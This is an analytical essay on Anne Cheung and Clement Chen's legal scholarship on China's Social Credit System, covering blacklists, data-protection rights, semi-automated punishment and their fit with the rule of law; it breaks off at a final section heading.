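# Anne S. Y. Cheung on automated state decisions and the rule of law in China

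## Cheung, Chen and the Social Credit System they study

Anne S. Y. Cheung is a professor of law at the University of Hong Kong who writes on privacy, freedom of expression and technology. She and Yongxi (Clement) Chen, a public lawyer at the Australian National University, have published two articles on China's Social Credit System, the set of state programmes through which authorities record, judge and respond to the "trustworthiness" of people and organisations. Cheung and Chen argue that officials use the system to profile and punish people in ways that neither data rights nor ordinary legal safeguards control. Their argument is relevant to automated state decisions because many punishments follow from a computer match between a person and an official list, with little new judgement by the authority that imposes them.

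### Two lawyers, two articles

Cheung studied law in Hong Kong, Toronto and London and took her doctorate at Stanford. The publications on her faculty page, HKU Law's *Prof. Anne Cheung*, include a 2003 book on self-censorship in the Hong Kong press and work on the blogs of Chinese judges and lawyers, location tracking, online shaming and Hong Kong's data protection law. She does not always put privacy first. Cheung (2021) argued for a public-interest defence to doxing, the publication of someone's personal details to expose or harass them, when the target holds a public duty and the details go no further than is needed to reveal the wrongdoing. She has also co-written papers on AI-assisted sentencing in drug-trafficking cases, so she is not hostile to computers in legal decisions as such.

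Chen approaches the subject through administrative power. He took his first degrees at Sun Yat-sen University and his doctorate in Hong Kong. His ANU profile lists work on freedom of information, judicial review and big data, along with a Hong Kong research grant for a project on "algorithm-assisted sanctions". He has also advised on the drafting of local Chinese legislation. Cheung and Chen state that they contributed equally to the second article, so it would be a mistake to divide their joint work between a privacy lawyer and an administrative lawyer.

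Their first joint article, *The Transparent Self under Big Data Profiling*, is in the 2017 volume of the *Journal of Comparative Law* but was published in February 2018. In it they ask whether China's local social credit laws give people real control over their own data. They compare typical local laws with three principles of international data protection: limits on collecting data, limits on using it, and a person's right to see and correct the record. In the introduction, which HKU Law posted as *Clement Chen & Anne Cheung on The Transparent Self under Big Data Profiling* (2018), they conclude that the local laws had largely failed to give people this control.

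The second article, *From Datafication to Data State*, appeared in *Law & Social Inquiry*, online in 2021 and in print in November 2022. Cheung and Chen ask what sets the Social Credit System apart when most of life is already turned into data, and how the system affects individual autonomy. They coin the term "data state" for a state that monitors, evaluates and controls people through data and leaves them little room to resist, and they warn that China may become one. Both articles cover the law before the Personal Information Protection Law, China's general data protection statute, took effect in November 2021.

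Cheung has since written about algorithms again, but not about Chinese officials' use of them. In a chapter of Chander and Sun's *Data Sovereignty* (2023), she argued that data protection built on consent fails once analysts can re-identify people from anonymised records and infer things that nobody disclosed. Her remedy is "data self-sovereignty", meaning effective control over one's own data, partly through outside help such as independent watchdogs and data intermediaries. Her examples come mostly from the COVID-19 pandemic. Singapore's government, for instance, promised to use contact-tracing data only to track the virus, and later admitted that the police could obtain it. She also wrote a 2023 paper with Chen and others on building a bank of legal questions with a language model. Her position on Chinese state decisions is therefore in the two joint articles. Chen has since written about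 the system alone, notably in a 2024 article on punishment under it, and the views in that article are his.

### How the system is built

The Social Credit System began in the early 2000s as a plan to reduce loan defaults. In the Leiden doctoral thesis *Trust is good, control is better*, Knight (2025) connects its growth to a series of scandals that Chinese scholars and politicians saw as a moral crisis. In 2008 alone, tainted infant formula killed six babies and put 54,000 others in hospital, and badly built schools collapsed in the Wenchuan earthquake. According to Knight, the Party instinctively looked for a technological fix.

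Cheung and Chen trace the same growth through the changing meaning of "credit". Officials first extended it from the ability to repay a loan to a trader's record of keeping contracts. In 2007 they added conduct that betrays the public rather than a contracting partner, such as making counterfeit goods or evading tax. In June 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, extended it again to cover harm to the environment, public safety and social security. It did so in the Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System, a policy document rather than a statute, which covered the years to 2020. The drafters wanted common standards, an evaluation system that "covers the entire society", and working rewards and punishments. They left much of the rest to ministries and local governments, which had wide discretion because neither the outline nor any other national policy document of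 the period defined "credit" or "social credit".

Since the official documents define so little, Cheung and Chen sort the system by what it does to citizens, and they distinguish three functions.

Financial credit rating is the oldest part of the Social Credit System. Since 2006, the central bank, the People's Bank of China, has run a Credit Reference Center that gathers loan and payment data and issues credit reports, much as credit bureaus do elsewhere. The reports are not purely financial, because they also list unpaid court judgments and administrative penalties.

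Market regulation and social governance covers far more. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's planning agency, oversees this part, and officials mostly judge whether someone has obeyed the law. They call conduct that falls short "trust-breaking" (*shixin*). The label covers deceit, such as telecommunications fraud, but also conduct that has little to do with trust in the ordinary sense. State Council guidelines of 2016, for example, list fire safety failures among the serious cases. Officials call the records that public bodies keep on such matters "public credit information".

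The system's remaining function is to promote official values. The Party counts *chengxin*, roughly honesty and promise-keeping, among its twelve "core socialist values", so the central government has called for "integrity dossiers" on students and credit records on lawyers, doctors, accountants and other professionals. Cheung and Chen distinguish this function from law enforcement because officials are judging people by standards of character that no legislature has enacted.

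The system has most of its effect through blacklists and redlists. A blacklist names people or organisations that officials consider to have seriously broken trust, and a redlist names those who deserve rewards. The early redlists covered law-abiding businesses in a few sectors. Between 2016 and 2018, officials added outstanding young volunteers and major poverty-relief donors.

The rules for a national blacklist are usually in a memorandum of understanding. This is an agreement among state and Party bodies, not legislation, and it sets which conduct puts a person on the list and which restrictions follow. One memorandum of January 2016 covers judgment defaulters, people who fail to carry out a court's ruling. The Supreme People's Court made this agreement with the Supreme People's Procuratorate, thirty-five bodies under the State Council, four agencies of the Party's Central Committee, two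 Party-supervised organisations and the China Railway Group. A person on such a list faces combined punishments, meaning restrictions from many of these bodies at once.

For that to work, a railway company has to know what a court in another province has decided. The National Credit Information Sharing Platform, which the National Development and Reform Commission has supervised since its launch in 2015, shares this information. Provinces and cities send it their records through their own platforms, and every authority of the party-state can consult it. Its software compares blacklists and redlists nationwide and automatically sends data to the bodies that impose combined punishments. The Credit China website makes part of the platform's contents public. Each citizen's social credit code is their identity card number, which makes it easy to match people to records. The central bank keeps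 its financial data in a separate database.

### No national score

None of this gives each citizen a single score, although many people outside China believe it does. Yu-Jie Chen, Lin and Liu were already correcting such myths from the international press in *Rule of Trust* (2018). In *Shaming the Untrustworthy and Paths to Relief in China's Social Credit System*, von Blomberg and Yu (2023) found that the image of an all-powerful score still circulated, although a growing number of observers point out that most of the programmes are low-tech.

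Social credit scores exist at the local level. Cheung and Chen report that at least twenty-one cities ran scoring programmes as of May 2019, and that these differed widely in what they counted and the consequences scores carried. They also report that by October 2020 national authorities had issued more than fifty memoranda, each for a regulatory field or an industry. By the end of that year, the legislatures of nine provincial-level regions had enacted social credit regulations, and seven more had them pending.

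Cheung and Chen's own description of the system changed between their first and second articles. The introduction to the first refers to people's "social credit scores" and to a "big data-driven" system, which is uncomfortably close to the popular picture. In the second, they write that only the financial function uses big data analytics, and only to a limited extent. The introduction to *Automating Governance in China*, a book on automated decisions by Chinese governments and companies, likewise puts some social credit functions at the simple end of the range, where clerks collect and enter data in the traditional way.

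The automated step in the Social Credit System is typically a check of whether a person is on a list, rather than a learning algorithm's prediction of who will misbehave. Cheung and Chen call this "semi-automation" because human officials make the original finding and the computer passes it on to everybody else. A lookup is easier to explain than a neural network, and in that respect easier to challenge, but it can still bar someone from a train or a job.

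### The system in 2026

China still had no national social credit statute on 17 January 2026, when NPC Observer last updated its page on the *Social Credit System Development Law*. In its *2024–2025 Action Plan for Building the Social Credit System*, the government had called for faster progress towards a national law and for legislation in every province.

Central policy has moved on from the 2014 outline. In March 2025 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued their *Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System* (2025). The Opinions describe social credit as a basic institution of the market economy and call for one system with uniform rules that covers every type of subject, including government bodies that break their own commitments. They also call for rewards and punishments to be reasonable and lawful. Backer, in *The Future of a Smart Society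 with Chinese Marxist-Leninist Characteristics* (2025), called this the first significant high-level general statement since 2014. That slightly overstates its novelty, because the same two offices had already issued a joint document on the system's "high-quality development".

The system now emphasises businesses, but it still covers individuals. In April 2026 the State Council's General Office set out a framework for evaluating companies' credit, partly to help small firms obtain finance, as Xinhua reported in *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026). In July 2026 the Liaoning provincial legislature approved the *Chaoyang Social Credit Regulations* (2026), in which the city's legislators define social credit as the state of acting in good faith and meeting legal or agreed obligations, and apply the definition to individuals as well as organisations. Cheung and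 Chen's complaint that earlier local laws turn obedience to the law into a measure of trustworthiness would fit this wording too, though they do not themselves apply it to the 2026 text.

Officials have also tried to limit what may go on record. The National Development and Reform Commission's note on the *National Basic Catalogue of Public Credit Information* (2025) sets out thirteen categories, among them court judgments, administrative records, professional titles and lists of serious trust-breakers. Public bodies may not enter anything else in a credit record unless laws, regulations or central policy documents provide for it. This is a real restraint on local bureaus that might add categories of their own, but a weak one on the central government, which can expand what may be recorded by issuing another policy document, without involving a legislature.

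Chen (2024), in *Disregarding Blameworthiness, Prioritizing Deterrence*, doubts that passing laws that merely endorse the existing punishments would fix the system at all. A statute might not be enough because lawyers expect more of a state decision than statutory authority.

### What the rule of law asks of a decision

In its plainest sense, the rule of law means that officials may act against a person only under rules that also bind the officials. Suppose a licensing office refuses a woman a restaurant licence because her name is on another authority's blacklist.

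The refusal needs a legal basis, meaning a law that permits the office to turn applicants down on that ground. An internal policy or an agreement between agencies is not normally enough, because officials wrote it without a legislature representing the people it burdens. The office must also have competence, which means that the law gives the power to this office and the office uses it for the purpose the law intended. For example, an office that regulates kitchen hygiene has no obvious authority to collect debts owed to someone else.

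In a fair procedure, the woman must be told the case against her and have a chance to answer it before the refusal takes effect, or soon afterwards if the matter is urgent. The office should give her its reasons, meaning the facts and the rule it relied on, in enough detail for her to dispute them. Review means that a body independent of the office, usually a court, can examine the refusal and overturn it. Lawyers call these protections due process.

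Proportionality concerns the outcome rather than the procedure. The burden must fit both the gravity of what she did and the purpose of the measure. A lifetime ban from the restaurant trade for once smoking on a train fails both requirements, even if the office gave her a careful hearing.

A computer could match her name to the blacklist without error and the refusal could still fail every one of these tests. A correct match shows that she is the person on the list, but not whether she should have been on it or whether a licensing office had any right to consider it. Cheung and Chen observe that the system's complaint procedure lets citizens object, in limited situations, to factual inaccuracies in their credit records, the one kind of error that good matching software already makes rare.

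## Do data rights restrain state profiling?

One answer to unfair profiling is to give people control over their records. In *The Transparent Self under Big Data Profiling*, Chen and Cheung applied three principles, on collection, use, and access and correction, to the credit rules of Shanghai, Wuxi, Wuhan, Hangzhou and Hubei province. They took the principles from the privacy guidelines of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The guidelines call for data to be collected by lawful and fair means and, where appropriate, with the person's knowledge or consent. They rule out using or disclosing the data for a new purpose unless the person consents or the law authorises it.

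The local rules did badly on this test, even though it is fairly easy for a government to pass. A legislature could satisfy the limit on use by authorising every use that officials want.

### What the local rules allowed

Chen and Cheung found that agencies needed no consent to send people's records to a city or provincial credit platform. Agencies also faced no purpose limitation, the rule against collecting data for one purpose and then using them freely for another. Local governments, not legislatures, mostly decided which data went in. The rules excluded some sensitive data, such as fingerprints, genetic data and religious beliefs. But only Hubei gave people a right to be told that an agency was sending a damaging record to the platform, and other laws or regulations could remove that right.

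The local drafters could have followed a stricter model, the 2013 national regulation on financial credit reporting. Under that regulation, a credit bureau normally needs a person's consent to collect data, and a lender must normally warn the person before passing on a bad record. The drafters borrowed much from it, but not these protections. Shanghai's experience suggests that requiring consent might not have been enough. The city's 2003 pilot rules required consent for records from outside government, but the city still added records of car rentals, overdue library books and electricity payments without asking for consent.

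Once a record was on the platform, other agencies could consult it in the course of their duties, and had to for some decisions, such as those on licences, procurement and subsidies. The person it described could not object. The local rules gave the agency that supplied the record no way to limit how others used it, although State Council measures of 2016 allowed such limits. Some cities required access logs or internal authorisation for staff. These controls may catch a clerk who looks up a neighbour, but they do not prevent unfair uses that are authorised.

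The rules on publication varied. In Hubei officials had to publish everything unless a law or regulation provided otherwise, Wuxi and Wuhan generally kept individuals' records private, and Shanghai and Hangzhou left the matter to the credit authorities. Meanwhile the central government was telling agencies to publish penalty decisions with people's names. Chen and Cheung see the case for exposing food safety offenders and people who defy court judgments, but they object to a catch-all category that includes everyone who evades an administrative penalty, however minor the fault. An agency's penalty is also less reliable than a court's judgment, because the agency is less impartial and follows looser rules of evidence, and a court may later overturn its decision.

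The only general limit on publication was that damaging records expired after five years, after which officials could neither disclose nor use them. But people had no say over what was published about them before then, and no local rule dealt with copies that others had already made.

All five places let people see their records and dispute errors, but people could not always enforce these rights in court. Chinese courts hear suits against agencies mainly over personal and property rights, and over other interests only where a law or regulation provides for it. A rule issued by a city government is not enough. Chen and Cheung found that people could sue for access to their credit records only in Shaanxi province and the cities of Wuxi and Taizhou, even though the system is meant to move records across jurisdictions.

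### Sesame Credit

On paper, private companies faced a stricter rule, because they needed a person's authorisation to see unpublished government records. Chen and Cheung's main example is Sesame Credit, a scoring service that the e-commerce company Alibaba launched in 2015. It scored users from 350 to 950 based on their own spending and borrowing, their friends' habits, and other sources, including the Shanghai and Hangzhou government platforms.

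Users had to sign up, but their score was ready as soon as they accepted the service agreement. Chen and Cheung conclude from this timing that the company had probably already collected and processed the data, so the authorisation came too late to satisfy either city's rules. The article has no evidence from inside the company, and a fast enough system could have fetched and scored the records after users accepted. Their explanation is still more likely for a service that was scoring tens of millions of people.

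In January 2015 the central bank told eight companies, including Sesame Credit, to prepare for financial credit reporting. Two years later it decided to license none of them, partly because some applicants had abused personal data. A Chinese regulator was therefore willing to refuse very powerful companies over privacy, but that doesn't mean anyone would refuse a ministry. Governments were also creating similar risks themselves. Shanghai's credit authority had hired a rating company to score 24 million residents from their public records, although the company was also selling credit services to local consumers and no law governed such outsourcing.

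If companies can collect consent after the fact, there is a case for regulating something other than consent. In the HKU Bulletin (2018), Cheung said she had been arguing for a "risk-based or harm-based regime" instead of an exclusive focus on notice and consent. She reasoned that big data collectors gather everything first and discover the purpose later, so people have no definite purpose to consent to. Under her approach, regulators would look at the particular use, how risky it is, and who later receives the data.

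She was speaking about big data in general, and one of her main examples was an American employer that linked health insurance premiums to fitness apps. She said that social credit in China was a governance issue as well as a privacy issue. That matters for her proposal because someone has to decide which uses of data are harmful, and if the government is doing the profiling, the decision-maker has to be independent of it.

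### The teacher who could not see his file

In 1983 the education authority in Rugao, a city in Jiangsu province, dismissed a primary school teacher named Xie for allegedly violating family planning policy. Decades later he asked to see his personal archive, the lifelong dossier that schools and state employers compile on a person, to find out how officials had reached the decision. He relied on the national regulation on open government information, in force since 2008, which lets people see government records about themselves. The education bureau refused, citing a 1991 rule on cadre archives that forbids people to consult their own archive or a close relative's.

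In 2011 the court in *Xie v. Education Bureau of Rugao City* ruled for the bureau, holding that personal archives are not government information. Chen and Cheung think the court plainly misapplied the law, and they seem to be right. The regulation defines government information as whatever agencies make or obtain while exercising their powers, which covers a dossier held by an education bureau. The regulation was also newer than the 1991 rule and outranked it, since a State Council department and a Party organ had jointly issued the rule. Courts in Jiangsu, Shandong and Inner Mongolia blocked access to personal archives in the same way in 2016.

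Chen and Cheung infer that Party rules might also override new statutory rights over credit records. Both personal archives and credit records contain assessments of how well people obey state-approved norms, and officials use both to select people. Their contents also overlap, since the honesty files that universities are supposed to keep on students cover cheating, unpaid loans and false job applications, all of which already belong in a student's personal archive.

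The comparison works well for those files but less well for blacklists. The Party keeps archives secret because it uses them to choose officials, whereas officials post blacklists on a public website. A court would struggle to justify keeping a record secret from the person it names when everyone else can read it. *Xie* is still relevant to credit records generally because it shows that a right can formally rank above a Party rule and still lose in court.

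### The law of 2021

The strongest reply to Chen and Cheung's article is that China now has a general data protection law. The comparison below applies their tests to rules they had not seen, and it represents their views only where it names them.

The National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), translated by Creemers and Webster (2021), also applies to state bodies (Article 33) and sets special rules for them. A state body must act within the powers and procedures set by laws or administrative regulations, and may handle no more data than its statutory duties require (Article 34). It must tell people what it is doing with their data, unless secrecy rules apply or telling them would impede those duties (Article 35).

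Article 13 lists seven grounds for handling personal data, and consent is only one. The state does not need consent when the handling is necessary for its statutory duties. European law has a similar ground, with good reason, since a tax office cannot depend on taxpayers' permission. But it means that people mostly lose the right to refuse, their strongest right against a company, when the state handles their data.

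Article 24 requires anyone who uses personal data to make automated decisions to ensure that the process is transparent and the results fair and impartial. When such a decision has a major effect on a person's rights or interests, the person may demand an explanation and may refuse a decision made solely by automated means. The article does not mention state bodies. In a survey chapter entitled *China*, Wang Xixin (2026), a professor of administrative law at Peking University, makes a logically sound argument that it applies to them, because the law covers state bodies and its special rules for them do not address automated decisions.

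It is less clear whether Article 24 covers the kind of automation that social credit mostly uses. Contrary to what Wang writes, the law does define "automated decision-making". Article 73 describes it as using computer programs to analyse or assess someone's behaviour, interests, or financial, health, credit or other status and then make a decision. Suppose a ticketing system finds a woman's identity number on a blacklist and refuses to sell her a seat. She could say that a program assessed her credit status and decided against her. The authority could reply that a judge put her on the list and the computer merely carried out the consequence, so the decision was not made *solely* by automated means. If that reply succeeds, the right of refusal does not cover semi-automated decisions in which a human was involved at an earlier stage.

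In his slides on *Legal Regulation of AI and Automated Decision-making in the Public Sector*, Chen (2024) discusses a related European case, a December 2023 ruling against the German credit bureau Schufa. Schufa argued that it had decided nothing because the bank had refused the loan. The European Court of Justice held that the automatic score was itself a decision because the bank relied on it so heavily. With a blacklist, the human judgement comes first and the automatic step follows, so the ruling would not settle the woman's case even if it bound Chinese courts. It does show that judges can choose to look past a formal division of labour.

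The remedies are better than those Chen and Cheung found in 2017. People may see, copy and correct their data, and may sue if the body holding it refuses. If the handling of their data harms them, the handler must compensate them unless it can prove that it was not at fault. Prosecutors may sue on behalf of large groups. The fines, up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of annual revenue, are designed for companies. If a state body fails in its duties, Article 68 instead provides for an order to correct the problem and discipline for those responsible. The order comes from another part of the same government, either a superior body or a data protection department.

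The law also feeds the system that it might restrain. Under Article 67, violations go into the offender's credit file, and officials publish them.

### Rules for recommendation algorithms

A second set of rules, the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by Creemers and Webster, 2022), took effect in March 2022. Online services that use algorithms to select, rank or push information must tell users that they do and publish the algorithms' basic principles. Users must be able to switch off personalised recommendations and delete the tags that the service has attached to them. A service whose algorithm has a major effect on users' interests must provide an explanation, and every service must have a working complaints channel. Services that can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the authorities. Creemers and Webster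 note that the drafters dropped an earlier ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags".

The *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) govern the use of algorithms to provide information to users over the internet, so they don't cover an agency's own decision about a person, such as refusing a licence. AGORA, a database of AI laws, classes them as applying mainly to the private sector. But they don't explicitly exempt public bodies, so they might well cover a government news app that ranks stories for its readers.

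### The old defects under the new rules

The law changes data collection less than one might hope. Agencies still do not need consent. They must now generally notify people, whereas in 2017 only Hubei required notice for damaging records. But the agency itself initially decides whether notice would interfere with its work.

The limits on data sharing between agencies are harder to assess. Article 23 requires separate consent before one handler passes data to another, but the statutory-duty ground appears to remove that requirement between agencies. Article 6, however, requires a clear purpose and handling directly related to it, the purpose limitation that Chen and Cheung found missing. Officials could try to satisfy it by stating a purpose as broad as promoting trustworthiness. Article 34 may be harder for them to satisfy, because it requires authority from a law or administrative regulation,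 and a memorandum of understanding between agencies is neither. On a strict reading, an agency with no other authority for using a record is breaking the law. This is a blacklisted person's most promising argument under the statute.

Data rights may not be the main obstacle to sharing data between agencies. In 2017 Chen and Cheung expected that most agencies would soon have access to all the credit records held by their counterparts across the country. Wang reports that data-sharing between agencies in general is still far from complete, despite the central mandate of 2016. Thornton, in *Grid Meets Web*, cites a Hangzhou data official who explained that local departments hold on to their data because it gives them power. Their reluctance to share gives citizens' privacy some protection, but citizens cannot invoke it.

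Published penalties are now somewhat easier to contest. The ban on disclosing data without consent probably does not apply where a statutory duty requires disclosure, as with sharing. But under Article 27 people may object when others reuse data already made public, and a reuse that has a major effect on them requires their consent. Anyone holding data must also delete it when the retention period ends. Together these provisions close much of the gap that Chen and Cheung found over copies of old records.

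The largest gain is in access and correction. A right that people could enforce in one province and two cities now applies nationwide, and they can sue to enforce it. There are exceptions for secrecy and for requests that would impede official duties. Article 72 adds that where "the law" contains provisions on archive management by governments, those provisions apply. Elsewhere the drafters wrote "laws or administrative regulations" when they meant both, so this exception seems to require a statute. The 1991 rule under which Xie lost is not a statute, but it should already have been overridden in 2011 because it was outranked.

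### How the rights work in practice

Wang reports that no citizen has sued the government over an automated administrative decision. Some people may have challenged such decisions on other grounds, without mentioning automation, but no court has had to decide whether Article 24 binds an agency or what counts as an adequate explanation. Wang Menglu (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China*, also finds enforcement inadequate and calls for stronger private claims and public regulators.

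The best-known test came in Henan province seven months after the data protection law took effect. Several rural banks there had frozen withdrawals, and depositors planned to travel to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest. During the pandemic everyone in China needed a health code, a coloured square on the phone that a program generated from health, location and government data. A green code allowed free movement. In June 2022 depositors' codes began turning red, which meant quarantine and no public transport.

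The city's own investigation found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 bank customers, according to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*. Of these, 446 had arrived in Henan and scanned a code there, while the other 871 were outside the province. *Chinese officials punished for changing health codes of bank depositors* (2022), a Reuters report in The Star, put the total in the thousands. Two senior officials in the city's epidemic command centre made the decision and had three other people carry it out.

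People chose which depositors to target and used an automated system to enforce that choice, so this was not an automated decision in the sense of Article 24. A depositor who exercised the right to refuse a solely automated decision would have been asking for human involvement, but people had already made the decision to turn the code red. The provisions that fit are those on purpose and necessity, since no health authority needs to quarantine people because of where they bank.

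The authorities did punish those responsible, but under Party discipline and the law on disciplining public officials. One official lost his posts, one was demoted and three people received demerits. Wang thinks the episode left the impression that the data protection law was more or less powerless against the state, and Yu and Zeuthen, in *Local Politics in the Age of Automated Decision-Making in China*, call the disciplining "performative". That may be too harsh, since the investigation named officials within a week. But according to Sixth Tone, the announcement did not explain how the officials had obtained the banks' client lists, which is where a data protection inquiry would have begun. Three weeks after the punishments, more depositors found that their codes had turned red, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022).

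Thornton mentions a Zhengzhou resident who filed an administrative petition against the provincial health authority after three days with a wrongly switched code. She also cites a news report from that June about a lawsuit over a yellow code, but does not give the outcome. If a court took the case, Wang's statement that there have been no court cases on automated decisions may need qualifying, though a code that officials switched by hand is a doubtful example of an automated decision.

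The end of the pandemic tested data rights more simply, because Article 47 requires handlers to delete data once it has served its purpose. In March 2023 Wuxi, one of the few cities where people could already sue for access in 2017, destroyed a billion pieces of health-code data in front of an outside auditor and a notary. Thornton found that few other places had done the same.

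## Can punishment by shared blacklist be lawful?

Data rights mostly help people whose records are wrong. They do much less for people punished unfairly on the basis of accurate records, the problem Cheung and Chen address in their second article. They argue that combined punishments, the restrictions that many authorities impose at once on a blacklisted person, are disproportionate by design, and that writing them into a national law would not make them proportionate.

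### How a debt becomes a travel ban

Suppose a man's noodle shop fails while he owes a supplier 300,000 yuan, and the supplier sues. A judge hears both sides, finds that the debt is real and orders him to pay. The judge gives reasons and the man has a chance to appeal, so up to this point he has had due process.

Suppose a man doesn't pay a court judgment because he has no money, and the court puts him on its list of judgment defaulters. The Supreme People's Court introduced the "trust-breaking" label in 2013 for people who *refused* to carry out a judgment, so someone at the court ought to decide whether he can't pay or won't. That decision matters more than any later one because nobody further along will ask the question again, and, as Cheung and Chen point out, the label does not show whether a person defaulted through hardship or on purpose. A warning, a hearing on his finances and written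 reasons would do the most good at this stage.

The court then publishes his name and identity number on a dedicated website and passes the entry to the other bodies that signed the 2016 memorandum on defaulters. Software compares identity numbers with the list and sends out the matches. Nobody finds facts or exercises discretion at this stage. If the number belongs to someone else, that person can ask for a correction but will struggle to object to the exposure itself. Chen (2019), in *Evolution of the Social Credit System*, found that Chinese courts do not treat public naming as an administrative penalty and have tended to deny people notice or a hearing beforehand.

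Next the man tries to buy a high-speed rail ticket, and the booking system rejects him. Nobody at the railway has looked at his case or has to, because the State Council told authorities in its 2016 guidelines to accept each other's findings. A punishing authority decides only whether the label triggers a restriction under the rules. Civil service recruiters later reject his job application for the same reason. He could ask them why, but the true answer would be that he is on the list, which he already knows.

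The blacklist also affects his daughter, because the memorandum bars defaulters' children from high-fee private schools. Courts in some cities have advised these schools to check applicants' parents against the list. She was not a party to the lawsuit, and no one has made a finding about her. Cheung and Chen compare this to the "guilt by kinship" of the political campaigns of the 1950s to 1970s, which contradicts the principle of individual liability in modern Chinese law. Officials reply that the ban stops debtors from moving money out of their creditors' reach. That is a fair answer when a parent is hiding money, but the ban would keep the girl out even if her grandmother offered to pay the fees, and excluding her then would not help repay the supplier.

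Punishment by shared blacklist is semi-automated. It works by matching names under fixed rules and doesn't need artificial intelligence. The legal problem comes from how the work is divided, because once a name is listed, each body adds a burden and none reconsiders the case.

The man could take one of those bodies to court, but Chen's review of cases up to 2019 is not encouraging. A Wuhan court quashed a measure on procedural grounds in 2016, and a Hangzhou court quashed another in 2018 because the agency had cited no legal basis. Between those rulings, a Sanming court upheld a combined punishment that rested entirely on a local government's policy documents. Chen knew of no reported case in which a court had considered whether such a punishment was proportionate, or even relevant to what the person had done.

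### What the label leaves out

Cheung and Chen argue that fairness requires judging each of a person's qualities in the setting where it matters, since a good doctor may be bad at paying bills. Officials instead rate all these qualities on one scale of trustworthiness, which Cheung and Chen call decontextualised evaluation. The scale doesn't account for why people acted as they did or for the differences between kinds of conduct. Because so much of it measures obedience to the law, Cheung and Chen conclude that officials are really rating how far the party-state trusts its citizens.

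This leads to disproportionate punishment. Under ordinary Chinese law, an offence creates a legal liability, and the penalty is supposed to fit the offence. Under the Social Credit System, officials also decide whether the offence was "seriously trust-breaking". If they decide it was, that label becomes the ground for further punishments. The label is the same for everyone who receives it, and national policy allows the same range of sanctions for very different kinds of misconduct. The label therefore cuts the link between liability and sanction. Any proportion between the offence and the original penalty is lost, and officials do not have to explain how they got from the offence to the further punishments.

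Cheung and Chen's best-known example is a rail notice of March 2018 that bars "seriously trust-breaking" people from high-speed trains for a set period. It covers people who refuse to pay court-ordered debts, people who run hospitals or pharmacies that broke their social security service agreements, and people punished for smoking in railway carriages. Cheung and Chen doubt that these people are equally to blame or do equal harm, and they are surely right. Still, the smoker's fault, though the smallest, is the only one of the three that has anything to do with trains, and railways in many countries would feel entitled to ban him for a while. A shorter ban for smokers would also make the punishments somewhat more proportionate.

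The customs example is harder to defend. Under a 2018 memorandum, a person who lies about being a blood relative of their spouse when registering a marriage cannot register a business as an "authorised economic operator", a customs status for trusted traders. The lie is an offence, but it has no bearing on whether the business declares its cargo honestly. The customs authority has the power to grant or refuse this status so that it can keep order in customs, but here it would be using that power to make people more afraid of the marriage registry. In most legal systems that would be a ground for challenging the decision, however small the burden on the applicant.

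Labelling is also convenient, which helps explain why it spread. In spring 2020 many provinces announced that they would blacklist people who evaded quarantine or hid contact with suspected COVID-19 patients. Officials could have punished this serious misconduct without treating it as a matter of trustworthiness.

### A program that keeps the circumstances

Cheung's work on sentencing shows that a computer can also help to weigh a person's circumstances. In 2020 she published a study with the computer scientist Ben Kao and others on predicting prison terms for drug trafficking in Hong Kong. The team launched a free public tool on the same subject in May 2021.

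HKU Bulletin's *Using AI to Predict Trafficking Sentences* (2021) describes how the program was designed. Legal experts supplied the steps judges follow: a starting point based on the type and weight of the drug, adjustments for aggravating and mitigating factors, a discount for pleading guilty, and principles for cases involving several drugs. Computer scientists then applied neural networks to about 3,000 judgments from 1998 to 2019 to estimate how many months each element adds to or subtracts from a sentence. The user answers four questions, about the drugs, the plea, and the aggravating and mitigating factors. The program then gives an estimated sentence, shows how much selected factors contributed to it, and links to relevant cases, according to HKU (2021).

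The South China Morning Post reported that the team said the program could predict sentences with up to 90 per cent accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many months off a prediction can be and still count as accurate. In the 2020 study, the researchers also examined whether the predictions were fair and whether the rules that judges follow had shifted over time.

The tool is intended for lawyers, social workers, teachers and the public, not judges. Although it is much more sophisticated software than a blacklist, it raises fewer of Cheung and Chen's objections because its estimate depends on the circumstances of the case, the user can see what influenced it, and a judge still decides the sentence.

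### The case for shared blacklists

The noodle seller's supplier went to court and won, but he has received nothing. For decades Chinese courts had great difficulty enforcing civil judgments, and when courts cannot enforce a right, that is also a failure of the rule of law. Cheung and Chen acknowledge that publishing defaulters' names nationwide, which began before the 2014 outline, did a remarkable amount to ease this problem.

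Some of the restrictions on debtors are also better aimed than they first appear. A debtor who buys first-class tickets is in effect spending his creditor's money. Groot reports in *Schemes, Dreams and Nightmares* that in November 2019 the authorities barred Wang Sicong, a billionaire's son, from first-class flights, high-speed trains and luxury purchases over an unpaid debt, and puts the number of people punished in similar ways at some 23 million. The legal system deserves some credit for being able to do this to a billionaire's son. Fixed rules help here, because a booking clerk who must refuse everyone on the list cannot sell exceptions.

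The lists also address real fraud and negligence. Officials have used them against producers of unsafe food and employers who repeatedly fail to pay migrant workers. A single regulator may be able to impose only a small fine, and shared records make it harder for an offender who has paid it to start again in another province.

This is a good defence of lists that enforce court judgments. Chen (2019) reports that people widely regard the punishment of judgment defaulters as legitimate, because it derives from the courts' power to carry out their rulings. But by Cheung and Chen's count, forty-five of the fifty-one national memoranda help administrative agencies enforce their own decisions, which the agencies often make without hearing the other side. Many of the resulting punishments are in substance administrative penalties or conditions on licences. Chen points out that under Chinese law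 only laws or regulations may create these, and a memorandum is neither. Without some other legal basis, those punishments are fairly plainly unlawful under China's own rules, however well they work.

Another point in the system's defence is that most memoranda allow "credit repair", in which people ask to come off a blacklist and have the restrictions lifted. Under a 2019 national policy, they can do this by correcting their wrongdoing, offering pro bono services or taking part in charity. Correcting the wrong makes sense as a condition, but Cheung and Chen doubt that unrelated good works restore anyone's trust, and they worry that the arrangement favours people with money and connections. The noodle seller, for example, cannot correct his default without money and is in no position to give to charity.

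### Chen on blame and deterrence

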